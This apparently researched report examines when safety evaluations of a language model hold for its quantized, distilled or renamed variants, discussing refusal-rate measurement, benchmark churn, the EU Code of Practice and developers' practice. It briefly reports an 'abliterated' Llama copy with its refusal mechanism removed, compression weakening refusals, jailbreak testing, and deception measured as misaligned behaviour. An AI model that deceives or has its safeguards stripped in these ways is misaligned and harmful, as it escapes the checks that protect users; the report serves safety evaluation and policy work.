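# When safety results for one AI model hold for a quantized, distilled or renamed version

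## Models, variants and what a safety result says

Safety evaluations test for ways an AI model could do harm, for instance by giving usable instructions for a weapon or deceiving the person who relies on it. Developers run them before a release, and government institutes and academic researchers run their own. Each evaluation covers one model, but the people who rely on the result often use a different one: a compressed copy that fits on a laptop, a cheaper model that learned from the first model's answers, or the same model under another name. In this report, the *original* is the tested model, and the *variant* is the model to which someone wants to apply the original's results.

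Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026) that an evaluation is valid only for the exact artifact tested. Taken literally, this would rule out reusing any safety result for a variant, which is normal practice. Ferrara himself reports that compressed models inherit the full model's evaluation and that hardly anyone rechecks them. Whether the practice is defensible depends on what the variant shares with the original and on which safety result is being reused.

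### From weights to a score

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly using examples. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in much of the research on variants, has about eight billion weights. When a user types a message, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

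What the user sees depends on both the weights and the setup around them. Whoever serves the model picks a *system prompt*, a text placed ahead of the user's message, such as an instruction to act as a customer-service assistant. A *chat template* wraps the conversation in markers that show where each turn begins and ends. *Sampling settings* govern the choice of the next token. The best known is the temperature, T. A token with raw score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), so a low temperature favours the top-scoring tokens and a high one gives the others more of a chance. At temperature zero the software takes the top token. The setup may also include *filters*, separate programs that check requests or replies and block some of them. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models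 with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

To score a model's safety, evaluators send it a set of requests and have a *judge*, which can be a person, rule or model, label the responses. An *item* is one test question or request with its scored response, and the *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The rate is easy to calculate, but the choices behind it are harder, as Larsen (2025) found in *The Instability of Safety*. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion weights, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draws). A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Refusal rates ranged from 78.5% for Google's Gemma 3 12B to 92.5% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. Much of that gap depends on how partial answers are counted, since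 they made up another 14.4% of Gemma's responses and 6.5% of Qwen's. If they count as refusals, the two rates become 92.9% and 99%.

Even with the weights unchanged, the label for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, changed at least once across the 20 runs. Some of this happened even at temperature zero, probably because of rounding in the chips and inconsistency in the judge. Replacing the judge also changed the measured refusal rate. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 83.1% when a larger Llama model did the labelling and 79.3% when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did. A refusal rate therefore depends on the settings, the requests and the judge as well as the model. Anyone comparing an original with a variant has to keep those three the same, or the difference may have nothing to do with the variant.

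### Three ways to make a variant

*Quantization* stores a model's weights in fewer bits, which changes each weight slightly. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. In the simplest scheme, the software divides each weight by a step size, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that number. When the model runs, the software multiplies the stored number by the step size. With a step of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 3 and comes back as 0.15. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B contains billions of these small errors, but its eight billion weights take up about 4 gigabytes instead of about 16.

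Quantization methods treat weights differently. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared several in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* of language models. One of these, QUIK, leaves the most influential groups of weights unrounded, while others encode several weights jointly. Two 4-bit copies of one model can therefore be different variants. As Ferrara points out, all these methods leave the training data, the training objective and the prompts unchanged.

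*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had its model R1 produce worked reasoning and then used it to fine-tune (further train) other models. Some researchers have got strong results from as few as 1,000 examples. A distilled variant has its own training history and may differ from the teacher in size and design. Anything the student takes from the teacher comes through the teacher's outputs, since none of the teacher's weights are copied.

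A *renamed model* is one that a company offers under a new name, with the same weights or with weights taken from another developer's model. For example, a firm might download an open model and sell access to it under its own brand. The weights may be identical, but the firm uses its own system prompt and filters. Developers also release their own models under more than one name. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

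### Four kinds of safety result

Some safety results are not about a model's weights, so ranking variants by how far their weights have moved is unreliable. That ranking would treat a result as most likely to hold for a renamed model and least likely to hold for a distilled one.

Some results concern **dangerous capability**, meaning the harmful things a model can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability roughly as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. Evaluators test, for example, whether a model can help with biological weapons or is skilled at cyberattacks. In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, places these tests before any safeguards are added, because their purpose is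 to find the upper limit of what the model can do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability, so failing to find one is only limited evidence that the model lacks it.

**Propensity** is what a model tends to do. A model may be able to guide someone through making a bioweapon and still not do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports experiments on four tendencies, including risk aversion and introversion. Systems with similar capabilities differed in these tendencies, and the differences predictably affected how well they did on tasks. The same model can also behave differently in different settings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a bare model's answers about hypothetical scenarios are a poor guide to what it does inside an agent, where surrounding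 software feeds it emails and files and turns its outputs into actions. They grant that the evidence is preliminary.

**Resistance to misuse** is how well the model holds up when a person wants something harmful from it. The easier test is how often it refuses plainly worded requests. The harder test uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Strictly speaking, refusing is also a tendency, but it deserves separate treatment because an adversary picks the prompts and can keep trying.

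The last type of safety result covers the **protection of the whole deployed system**, including its filters and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers repeat these tests whenever they fine-tune the model further, change its safeguards, add a tool or build it into a larger system. By that standard, developers should test again after changing the filters, even if the model's weights stay the same.

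The same change can leave a model's average score on a test of safety knowledge intact but make its replies much less safe, so one safety result may still hold when another does not. Kharinaev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and an "abliterated" copy, which lacked the internal directions that produce refusals. Both averaged 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model understands safety concepts, although scores on particular topics changed. Five linguists also read the two models' free-form replies to 1,067 risky questions and rated 90.59% of the original's replies as safe, compared with 58.67% of the copy's.

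Safeguards can greatly change a model's protection against misuse without changing its abilities. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity, but it made no progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking when its filters blocked the replies.

### The inference, premise by premise

Someone who applies the original's result to a variant is arguing by analogy. An analogical argument, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that some further similarity exists. Spelled out for models, it runs:

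1. The original has safety property S.
2. The variant matches the original in respects R.
3. Matching in R is enough for S.

So the variant has S.

Premise 1 comes from the safety evaluation, so it depends on the items, settings and judges as described above. Premise 2 comes from comparing the two models. Premise 3 is about how R and S are related in general, so comparing the two models on R cannot establish it. For example, two keys whose colours match exactly may not open the same locks, because that depends on their profiles.

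Philosophers have long noticed that analogies need a link of this kind. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* recounts Todd Davies and Stuart Russell's 1987 proposal that a "determination rule" must connect the shared properties to the one being carried over. Under the strict form of this rule, any two models alike in R are alike in S. *By Parallel Reasoning*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises a later theory that requires only a "prior association" between the properties and some potential for it to generalize. This makes the conclusion plausible rather than certain, which is probably the most anyone can hope for with neural networks.

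The choice of R determines which premise is hard to support. If R is "identical weights, settings and filters", premise 3 is close to trivial, but premise 2 is false of nearly every variant worth asking about. If R is "a similar average score on a few benchmarks", premise 2 is easy to show, and the whole difficulty is in supporting premise 3.

*Benchmark parity* is the claim that two models are equivalent because their average benchmark scores are close. This argument is easy to make, but the scores support only a version of premise 2. Premise 3 is usually assumed without argument, and it is sometimes false. For example, the abliterated Llama matched the original's SafetyBench average to the decimal, but its rate of safe replies to risky questions fell far short of about nine in ten.

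The case for carrying a safety result over to a new model is stronger for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers compare a new model with one already assessed. A developer can argue that the new model poses acceptable risk because it is broadly less capable than a model that was safe without safeguards, or because it is about as capable as a model that specific safeguards made safe and will get similar safeguards. The Forum wants the benchmarks used in this comparison to correlate strongly with broader capabilities, which is an argument for premise 3. It also concedes that a model could look similar on general tests and still have improved in a narrow, dangerous domain. This reasoning does not apply to refusals, because a model's ability in chemistry does not determine whether it will refuse dangerous chemistry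 questions.

Anthropic relied on a much stronger R when it launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5, and inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because the two share an underlying model. That inference is reasonable for a propensity, but it would fail for the protection of the deployed system, which deliberately differs between the two products.

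In educational and psychological testing, the standard view is that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this argument-based view to machine learning, under which whoever uses a score has to state the intended inference and the conditions under which it holds. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats the inference from one AI system to another as a separate step that needs its own evidence, even if every other step in the argument is sound.

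### A running example

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests to the original model, and the judge labels 900 of the responses as refusals. The evaluator then sends the same requests to a 4-bit copy, with the same system prompt, chat template, sampling settings and judge. The copy refuses 895. The refusal rates are 90.0% and 89.5%, so the *net difference*, the variant's average score minus the original's, is −0.5 percentage points.

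In the argument, S is something like "refuses about nine in ten plainly worded harmful requests", a result about resistance to misuse. The evaluator decides before the test how far below 90% still counts as "about" by setting an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference they will treat as unimportant. The two totals don't determine the *churn*, the share of items on which the two models' scored results differ in either direction. The numbers are invented, but real ones can be even closer. Linguists rated 90.59% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's replies as safe, and 90.75% of the replies from a 4-bit copy that Kharinaev and colleagues made with QUIK.

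## What regulators and developers accept as similar enough

The safety chapter of a European Union code of practice from July 2025 sets conditions under which a developer may treat one model as about as safe as another and skip part of the safety work. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The safety chapter covers only models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones on the market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

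Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories, although people make many compressed and distilled variants of their open models.

### The conditions

In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask a developer to name a "safe reference model" and then show that the new model is "similarly safe or safer". The developer does this separately for each systemic risk. These risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. A model can therefore be similarly safe for cyberattacks and still need a full assessment for biological weapons.

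A model can serve as the reference if:

- it was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its risks were judged acceptable and the EU's AI Office has its report;
- the developer has enough visibility into its architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and *affordances* (for instance, the tools it can use);
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

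The new model is then similarly safe or safer if:

- the developer, after looking for risks, foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error";
- the developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

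Small gains in capability don't count if they don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

These conditions require more than matching benchmark scores. In the argument by analogy, matching scores supply part of premise 2, and the other conditions are meant to support premise 3, the claim that matching in these respects is enough for safety. But only the benchmark condition requires a number, and a developer can meet the others by thinking carefully and finding no problems.

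The benchmark condition also lets any lower score pass. That makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a model that knows less virology is less useful to someone making a weapon, but not for refusal rates, where a lower score is worse. Slightly different wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, makes it clearer that the benchmarks have to measure general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. A drop in refusals therefore has to be caught under the condition on known differences, and a developer that has not measured refusals in the new model may not know of any.

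### Which version counts

A commercial model usually exists in several versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In most of the chapter, "model" means all the versions that together make up the risk. These include the most advanced version, that version with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. In comparisons between models, however, the glossary defines "model" as a single version.

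Under the exception, a developer must compare the new model with a single version of the original. If one version has strong filters and another has none, the developer cannot combine the benchmark scores from one with the record of safe use from the other and call the result a reference model. The same rule applies to a separate exemption in the chapter, under which a developer need not protect a model's weights from theft if some openly downloadable model is more capable.

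### What the developer may skip

A similarly safe model brings relief from four duties, but the conditions for the relief differ.

- **Outside testing before release** (Appendix 3.5). The developer need not bring in independent evaluators for the risk in question.
- **Outside access after release** (Measure 3.5). It need not give independent evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning and its least protected version. It must still monitor the model itself.
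- **Six-monthly updates** (Measure 7.6). It need not send the AI Office a fresh report every six months, provided the model is similarly safe for every risk identified.
- **Published summaries** (Measure 10.2). It need not publish a summary of its report on the model. It can also keep the summary of its general safety framework unpublished if all its models are similarly safe.

The developer must still give the AI Office a report on the model before release. In it, the developer must justify the choice of reference model, show how the new model meets each condition and explain why there is no outside evaluator.

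METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical company. The framework illustrates how a developer might apply the rule. The company would run lighter evaluations to confirm that the new model stays within established bounds, and would reduce outside evaluation and monitoring for the risks where it has shown similarity. It would still assess the other risks in full. The Code is less clear about lighter internal testing. It generally lets a developer skip repeating parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", which leaves the developer to judge how much of the original model's testing still applies.

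Similarity can also count against a model, because a serious incident involving a "similar model" is one of the listed grounds for revising a risk report. If a 4-bit copy helped someone carry out a cyberattack, the developer might have to revise the original model's report.

### A 4-bit copy

In the running example, the original refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and the copy refuses 895. If the original has passed a full assessment and its developer also makes the copy, the original qualifies as a reference, because the developer can see everything about its own model.

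The copy has the same architecture and would probably meet the benchmark condition, since rounding tends to leave scores the same or slightly lower. Whether it creates a new risk scenario depends on how the developer releases it. If the original runs only on the company's servers and the copy is a file anyone can run on a laptop, users can remove the safeguards and the company can no longer monitor them. The chapter lists release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of risk, so a developer could hardly call that the same scenario. If both run on the company's servers with the same filters, the copy probably creates no new risk scenario.

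If the developer tested refusals, five more failures in 1,000 are a known difference. The chapter gives no figure for a "material" increase in risk or a "negligible" margin of error, so two developers could reach different conclusions about the same five failures. If the developer didn't run the test, it might argue that it knows of no difference. That argument is weaker now that researchers have published cases in which compression made models refuse less, because a documented loss is easier to foresee.

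Instead of relying on the similarity rule, the developer may be able to treat the copy as another version of the same model, since the glossary's examples of versions are not a complete list. The report on the model would then have to describe the copy, any difference in its risks and how test scores compare across versions. The developer would have to do a full reassessment only if it had reasonable grounds to think its case for acceptable risk no longer held. This route is arguably better for safety, because a widely used copy would count towards the risk the developer has to assess.

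### A distilled student

A teacher model can serve as the reference for its student if the same developer trained both. If another company trained the student on answers bought through the teacher's public interface, that company cannot use the teacher as the reference or rely on its safety result, because it has no access to the teacher's weights or to the other information needed for a full assessment.

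When a developer distills its own model into a smaller one, the student will usually score below its teacher and easily meet the benchmark condition. The exception is a student trained for a narrow purpose, such as a chemistry assistant, which could score below its teacher on general tests but above it on questions about toxic compounds. The benchmarks would detect this only if they covered chemistry, which the Future of Life Institute's wording would require and the word "relevant" in the other text presumably does too.

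The student's architecture and training history differ from the teacher's, but a difference disqualifies the student only if it could foreseeably raise the risk. Having fewer weights doesn't do that, but missing safety training might, since a student that learned only from worked mathematics has seen few refusals to imitate. The developer would have to train the student to refuse or put the teacher's filters around it, and then check that the training or filters work. The benchmark condition is of little help for loss of control, even in the best case, because that risk depends partly on what a model tends to do, which capability tests don't measure.

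### Is it a good rule?

The main argument for the rule is that it saves repeated work on a family of models. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of Anthropic's three sizes of Claude. Campos explains that a developer that can demonstrate the safety of the largest, Opus, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku will have little left to do for the smaller two. This could save a lot of work, because the chapter treats at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations and asks for evaluators with a doctorate or comparable experience, who are in short supply. Retesting Haiku would also take time away from testing Opus, which is probably the more dangerous model.

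I think this is usually right for dangerous capabilities, for the reason the Frontier Model Forum gives. The argument is weaker for refusals and for protection of the whole system, where a smaller model can easily do worse than a larger one.

The rule also lets a model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 serve as a reference without having had the full assessment, as long as the developer has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. Premise 1, that the original has the safety property, is then supported only by the absence of known problems. This gap will matter less as new models outscore those of early 2025.

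A more lasting objection is that few people may be able to catch a mistake. The exemption removes the outside evaluators and the public summary, so apart from the developer, only the AI Office may see the argument for similarity. Someone who builds a product on the smaller model may have no way to learn that its safety result came from a larger one. Publishing the justification would take the developer little work and would preserve the savings on testing.

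The chapter seems to guard against long chains of comparison, in which each model is slightly worse than the last and the final one is much worse than the first. A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, which presumably rules out a model that skipped parts of it as "similarly safe", though the chapter does not state this explicitly.

### When someone else makes the variant

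Many compressed copies come from people who downloaded an open model, and the Code binds only its signatories. The AI Act itself can apply to a company that modifies another's model. Under an indicative rule in the Commission's guidelines on the Act, the company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Rounding weights to 4 bits takes a tiny fraction of that, as do fine-tuning an existing model on 1,000 of a teacher's answers and the abliteration that made Llama 3.1 8B's replies so much less safe. Computing power is a poor guide to how much safety a modification removes, though it is a reasonable guide to how much the modification could add to a model's capabilities.

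US state laws also rely on computing power, though New York's RAISE Act originally went further. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. As the law firm Alston & Bird explains, it also covered models distilled from these if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, so it would have missed models distilled for less.

The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought New York's definition of a frontier model into line with California's. It dropped the cost threshold and the clause on distillation, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations, and small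 models fall far short of that. Training a model with eight billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

Variants of a frontier model can still trigger a duty to report. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* notes that New York requires a developer to publish a report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions when it deploys a "new or substantially modified" model. California's SB 53 has the same trigger and requires the largest developers to add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The California statute gives no numerical test for "substantially", so a developer that releases a 4-bit copy of a frontier model has to decide for itself whether the change is substantial. Rounding alters nearly every weight but usually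 has little effect on average scores. Neither state's reporting rule sets out conditions like the EU's for reusing an earlier result.

### What developers do

Developers' own documents show that they reuse some safety results and repeat other tests. Anthropic published a separate system card, or safety test report, for Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model it released in October 2025. It tested Haiku 4.5 separately for help with weapons and concluded that it could release the model with lighter protections than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also ran a new automated test for misaligned behaviour, on which Haiku 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5. Reusing Sonnet 4.5's results would have overstated Haiku 4.5's risk in both areas.

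Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. Reusing protections is safer than reusing a reassuring test result, because if Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5, the mistake blocks some questions from legitimate chemists. The protections may not work equally well on both models. A filter that screens requests before they reach the model should carry over better than trained refusals, which depend on each model's weights.

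When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, it considered separately for each type of safety result whether earlier results still applied. The release consists of two open models, fine-tuned from OpenAI's earlier gpt-oss models to sort content according to a policy the user supplies. OpenAI did not intend them for conversation, but anyone who downloads an open model can chat with it. OpenAI therefore ran new tests of how they handle disallowed requests and jailbreaks in conversation, and compared the results with those of the gpt-oss models.

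OpenAI relied on earlier work to assess the dangerous capabilities of gpt-oss-safeguard. Before releasing gpt-oss, it had fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. It judged that this estimate still held for gpt-oss-safeguard because the fine-tuning that produced the new model had added no biological or cybersecurity data. This is a better argument than similar scores would have been, because it explains why the change should not have affected dangerous capabilities. The same reasoning would not have covered refusals, which fine-tuning can weaken even when the training data is harmless, but OpenAI did test those again.

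## What equal benchmark scores show

A model's average benchmark score can stay the same after compression even if many of its individual results change. Developers who release a compressed model usually rely on average scores a fraction of a point apart to show that it matches the original.

In the running example, the original refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and its 4-bit copy refuses 895. Suppose the evaluator compares the two models request by request and finds that the copy answers 60 requests the original refused and refuses 55 the original answered.

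| | Copy refuses | Copy answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Original answers | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

The net difference is still −0.5 percentage points (55 − 60 = −5 requests), but the churn is 55 + 60 = 115 requests, or 11.5%.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that relates the change in score to the number of items that change. If V of N items change, and a fraction f of those changes are improvements, the score moves by V(2f − 1)/N. Counting a new refusal as an improvement, V is 115 and f is 55/115, or about 0.478, so the score moves by −0.005. A score barely moves if few items change, or if many change but the changes are split almost evenly between improvements and declines.

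It is hard to tell from the totals which of these happened. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models with 60% accuracy could both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions. By the same reasoning, refusal totals of 900 and 895 could mean churn of anywhere from 0.5% to 20.5%.

Churn can matter even if the refusal rate holds steady. The original answers 100 of the 1,000 requests and the copy answers 60 that the original refuses, so someone with access to both models can get answers to 160. With the lowest churn that the totals allow, that number would be 105. The changed requests may also differ in how harmful they are. If the 60 newly answered requests are about nerve agents and the 55 newly refused ones are about picking locks, the copy is much more dangerous than a half-point drop in the refusal rate suggests.

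### Why the changes nearly cancel

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) compared compressed models with their originals by counting *flips*, another name for churn, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven sets of questions, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original's, while flips reached 13.6%. Only one scheme, which kept 8 bits per weight, produced a negligible number of flips.

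It seems odd that the flips balance. MMLU, one of the benchmarks, has four options per question. Any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a change to a wrong answer has only about a one in three chance of making it right. Random changes should therefore lower the score.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's confidence in its answers. They measured the gap between the probabilities the model gave its top two options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small rounding errors can more easily reverse a narrow gap, so wrong answers change more often. A 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the original had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, about 30 right answers would have become wrong. About 53 wrong answers would have changed, and perhaps 20 of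 those would have become right. The score would have fallen by only one percentage point, even though about 50 answers had switched between right and wrong.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the losses from 4-bit compression fall disproportionately on questions where the original model already had low confidence. This also supports the idea that compression mostly changes answers the original model was unsure about.

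Refusals may follow the same pattern, although Dutta and colleagues did not test them. In the running example, the copy changed the response to 55 of the 100 requests the original answered, but to only 60 of the 900 the original refused. This would make sense if most of the requests the original answered were borderline.

Dutta and colleagues also argue that flips are a sign of lower quality. They had GPT-4 score the models' replies out of ten in 80 short conversations. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 and a 4-bit copy of it scored 7.02. But a 4-bit copy of the smaller Llama 2 13B scored higher than its original, 6.81 against 6.52. They attribute this to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could account for much of the larger model's loss. They describe flips as only a warning, which may or may not lead to visibly worse results.

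### A survey of 1,707 comparisons

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured churn using question-by-question results that others had published for compressed models and their originals, with 1.3 to 405 billion weights. Across 1,707 paired comparisons, the median churn was 12.0% and the median net difference, ignoring direction, was 2.2 points.

In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same score as the original, but in 128 of these the two models still differed on individual items. The most extreme case was a set of 198 geography questions, on which Baize v2 and its compressed copy each got 85 right. The copy got 34 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and correctly answered 34 that the original had got wrong.

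Of the comparisons, 1,398 involve volunteers' copies of 2023 models, and the other 309 involve one company's newer copies of Llama 3.1. Median churn was 13.7% in the older group and 4.8% in the newer one, so compression now changes models much less. The median net difference fell in the same proportion, from 2.6 points to 0.9, so churn was still about five times the net difference.

That factor of five depends partly on the size of the tests. Changes in random directions cancel more completely over 10,000 questions than over 200, so larger tests would tend to give a higher ratio. About three-quarters of Singh's comparisons cover a single subject from MMLU, and many are small. Of the 1,707 comparisons, 1,207 had too few questions to establish either that the scores really differed or that any difference was below 2 points.

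Singh says the public record is not a random sample. The older results exist only where someone chose to submit both the original and the copy to a public leaderboard, and the company that made the newer copies tested them itself. All the benchmarks measure capabilities such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The survey is good evidence that equal scores can hide many changes, but it doesn't show how often a 4-bit copy and its original differ on whether to refuse a harmful request.

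### What published claims leave out

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performed about as well as its original. They came from research papers, model cards (the documents that accompany a released model) and software companies' documentation. None of the sources had set an equivalence margin in advance. Ten made the claim only in words such as "negligible". The other six gave a measured result, such as the percentage of the original's score that the copy retained. A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the result can always choose one that the model passes.

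None of the sources had released item-by-item results for the tasks behind its claim, though three had done so for other tasks. Without those results, nobody outside the organisation can fill in the two-by-two table or calculate the churn. In two cases, the main evidence was a chart from which Singh could not extract numbers.

Singh does not call any of the claims false. Of the eleven claims that came with enough information to check, ten relied on tests with enough items to support equivalence within 2 points, assuming typical churn. The exception was the test in the paper that introduced GPTQ, a compression method. It had 1,838 items, but Singh's formula called for 2,010. The formula requires fewer items when churn is lower, so that test would also have been large enough with slightly lower churn.

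The audit therefore found mainly a reporting problem, at least for claims about average capability scores. Fixing it would take little effort, because a developer can write down a margin before testing, and the item-by-item results for a few thousand questions take up only a few megabytes.

### Two copies from the same recipe

Average scores are even less informative when someone is choosing between two compressed copies. GPTQ and a rival method, AWQ, both use a sample of text, the *calibration data*, to minimize the damage from compressing a model. Singh tested whether the choice of sample affects which method performs better. For each of four models, Singh drew five samples from the same collection of web text and used each sample to make one 4-bit copy with GPTQ and another with AWQ. Singh then tested all the copies on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

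In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, GPTQ scored higher with at least one sample and AWQ scored higher with at least one other. On the mathematics problems, for instance, the GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5 7B beat the AWQ copy by 2.2 points with one sample and lost by 2.3 with another. Averaged over all five samples, the methods' scores were 0.6 points apart, while the paired copies differed on 17.7% of the problems.

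The mathematics results are noisy because Singh used only 1,000 problems. Relying on a single sample is risky, but averaging over five made the rankings steadier. In six of the eight combinations, the average winner rarely changed when Singh resampled the data.

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ranked GPTQ above AWQ on chat and coding tasks, by 2.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.8 points for Llama 3.1 70B. They attribute GPTQ's lead partly to better settings and better calibration text. In Singh's experiment, the gap between the two methods for Llama 3.1 8B on the mathematics problems ranged from 2.3 points in GPTQ's favour to 3.6 points in AWQ's. The tasks were different, but a ranking based on gaps of about one to three points might not hold for a new sample.

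A label like "Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit, GPTQ" therefore doesn't identify a single variant. Two people who use the same method and settings but different calibration text will get different weights. A safety test of one copy is evidence about the other, but it doesn't test the other directly.

### The case for parity

Average scores are easy to produce and repeat because software can put the same questions to every model and mark the answers. In October 2024, Red Hat, a software company that publishes compressed models, reported on more than half a million evaluations of Llama 3.1, which tested 8-bit and 4-bit copies of the model in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion weights). The copies kept roughly 99% of the original's average score on an older group of benchmarks and at least 96% on a harder group. In coding tests, the 8-bit copies kept 99.9% of its score and the 4-bit copies kept 98.9%.

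Red Hat had used the older benchmarks to tune its compression settings, so the harder group gives a fairer test. However, the small models' scores on the harder group were noisier. On some of those tasks, even the original did little better than guessing, and two models that are both guessing will have similar scores even if they differ in other ways.

Average scores are good at revealing severe damage. Kurtić and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an 8-bit copy of the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 10 points below another 8-bit version. With better tuning, they cut the loss to 0.7 points. Very heavy compression is also easy to spot. In Rababah and colleagues' tests, a 2-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B scored 54% on a set of school science questions, while 4-bit copies scored about 62%. A developer who sees a drop like that can reject the copy without checking individual answers.

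An average may also be what the user needs. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the benchmark closely resembles the work the model will do. If someone only wants to know how often the 4-bit copy refuses requests like the 1,000 in the test, 89.5% is the right figure, and churn matters mainly because it affects how precisely the copy can be compared with the original.

The overall refusal rate is less useful when people send a different mix of requests from the benchmark's. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 requests are about chemical weapons, and these include all 60 newly answered requests but none of the 55 newly refused ones. The copy's refusal rate on chemical weapons is then 30 percentage points lower than the original's. A user who asks only about chemical weapons would see none of the 55 new refusals.

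None of Red Hat's benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so equal scores on them don't show whether it does. Equal scores on SafetyBench didn't show this for the abliterated Llama either.

### Churn without a worse model

High churn does not prove that a variant is worse, or even that it differs from the original. Suppose the original always refuses 800 of the 1,000 requests and is equally likely to refuse or answer each of the other 200. It will refuse about 900 in any run, but two runs of the original will differ on about 100 requests, which is a churn of 10%.

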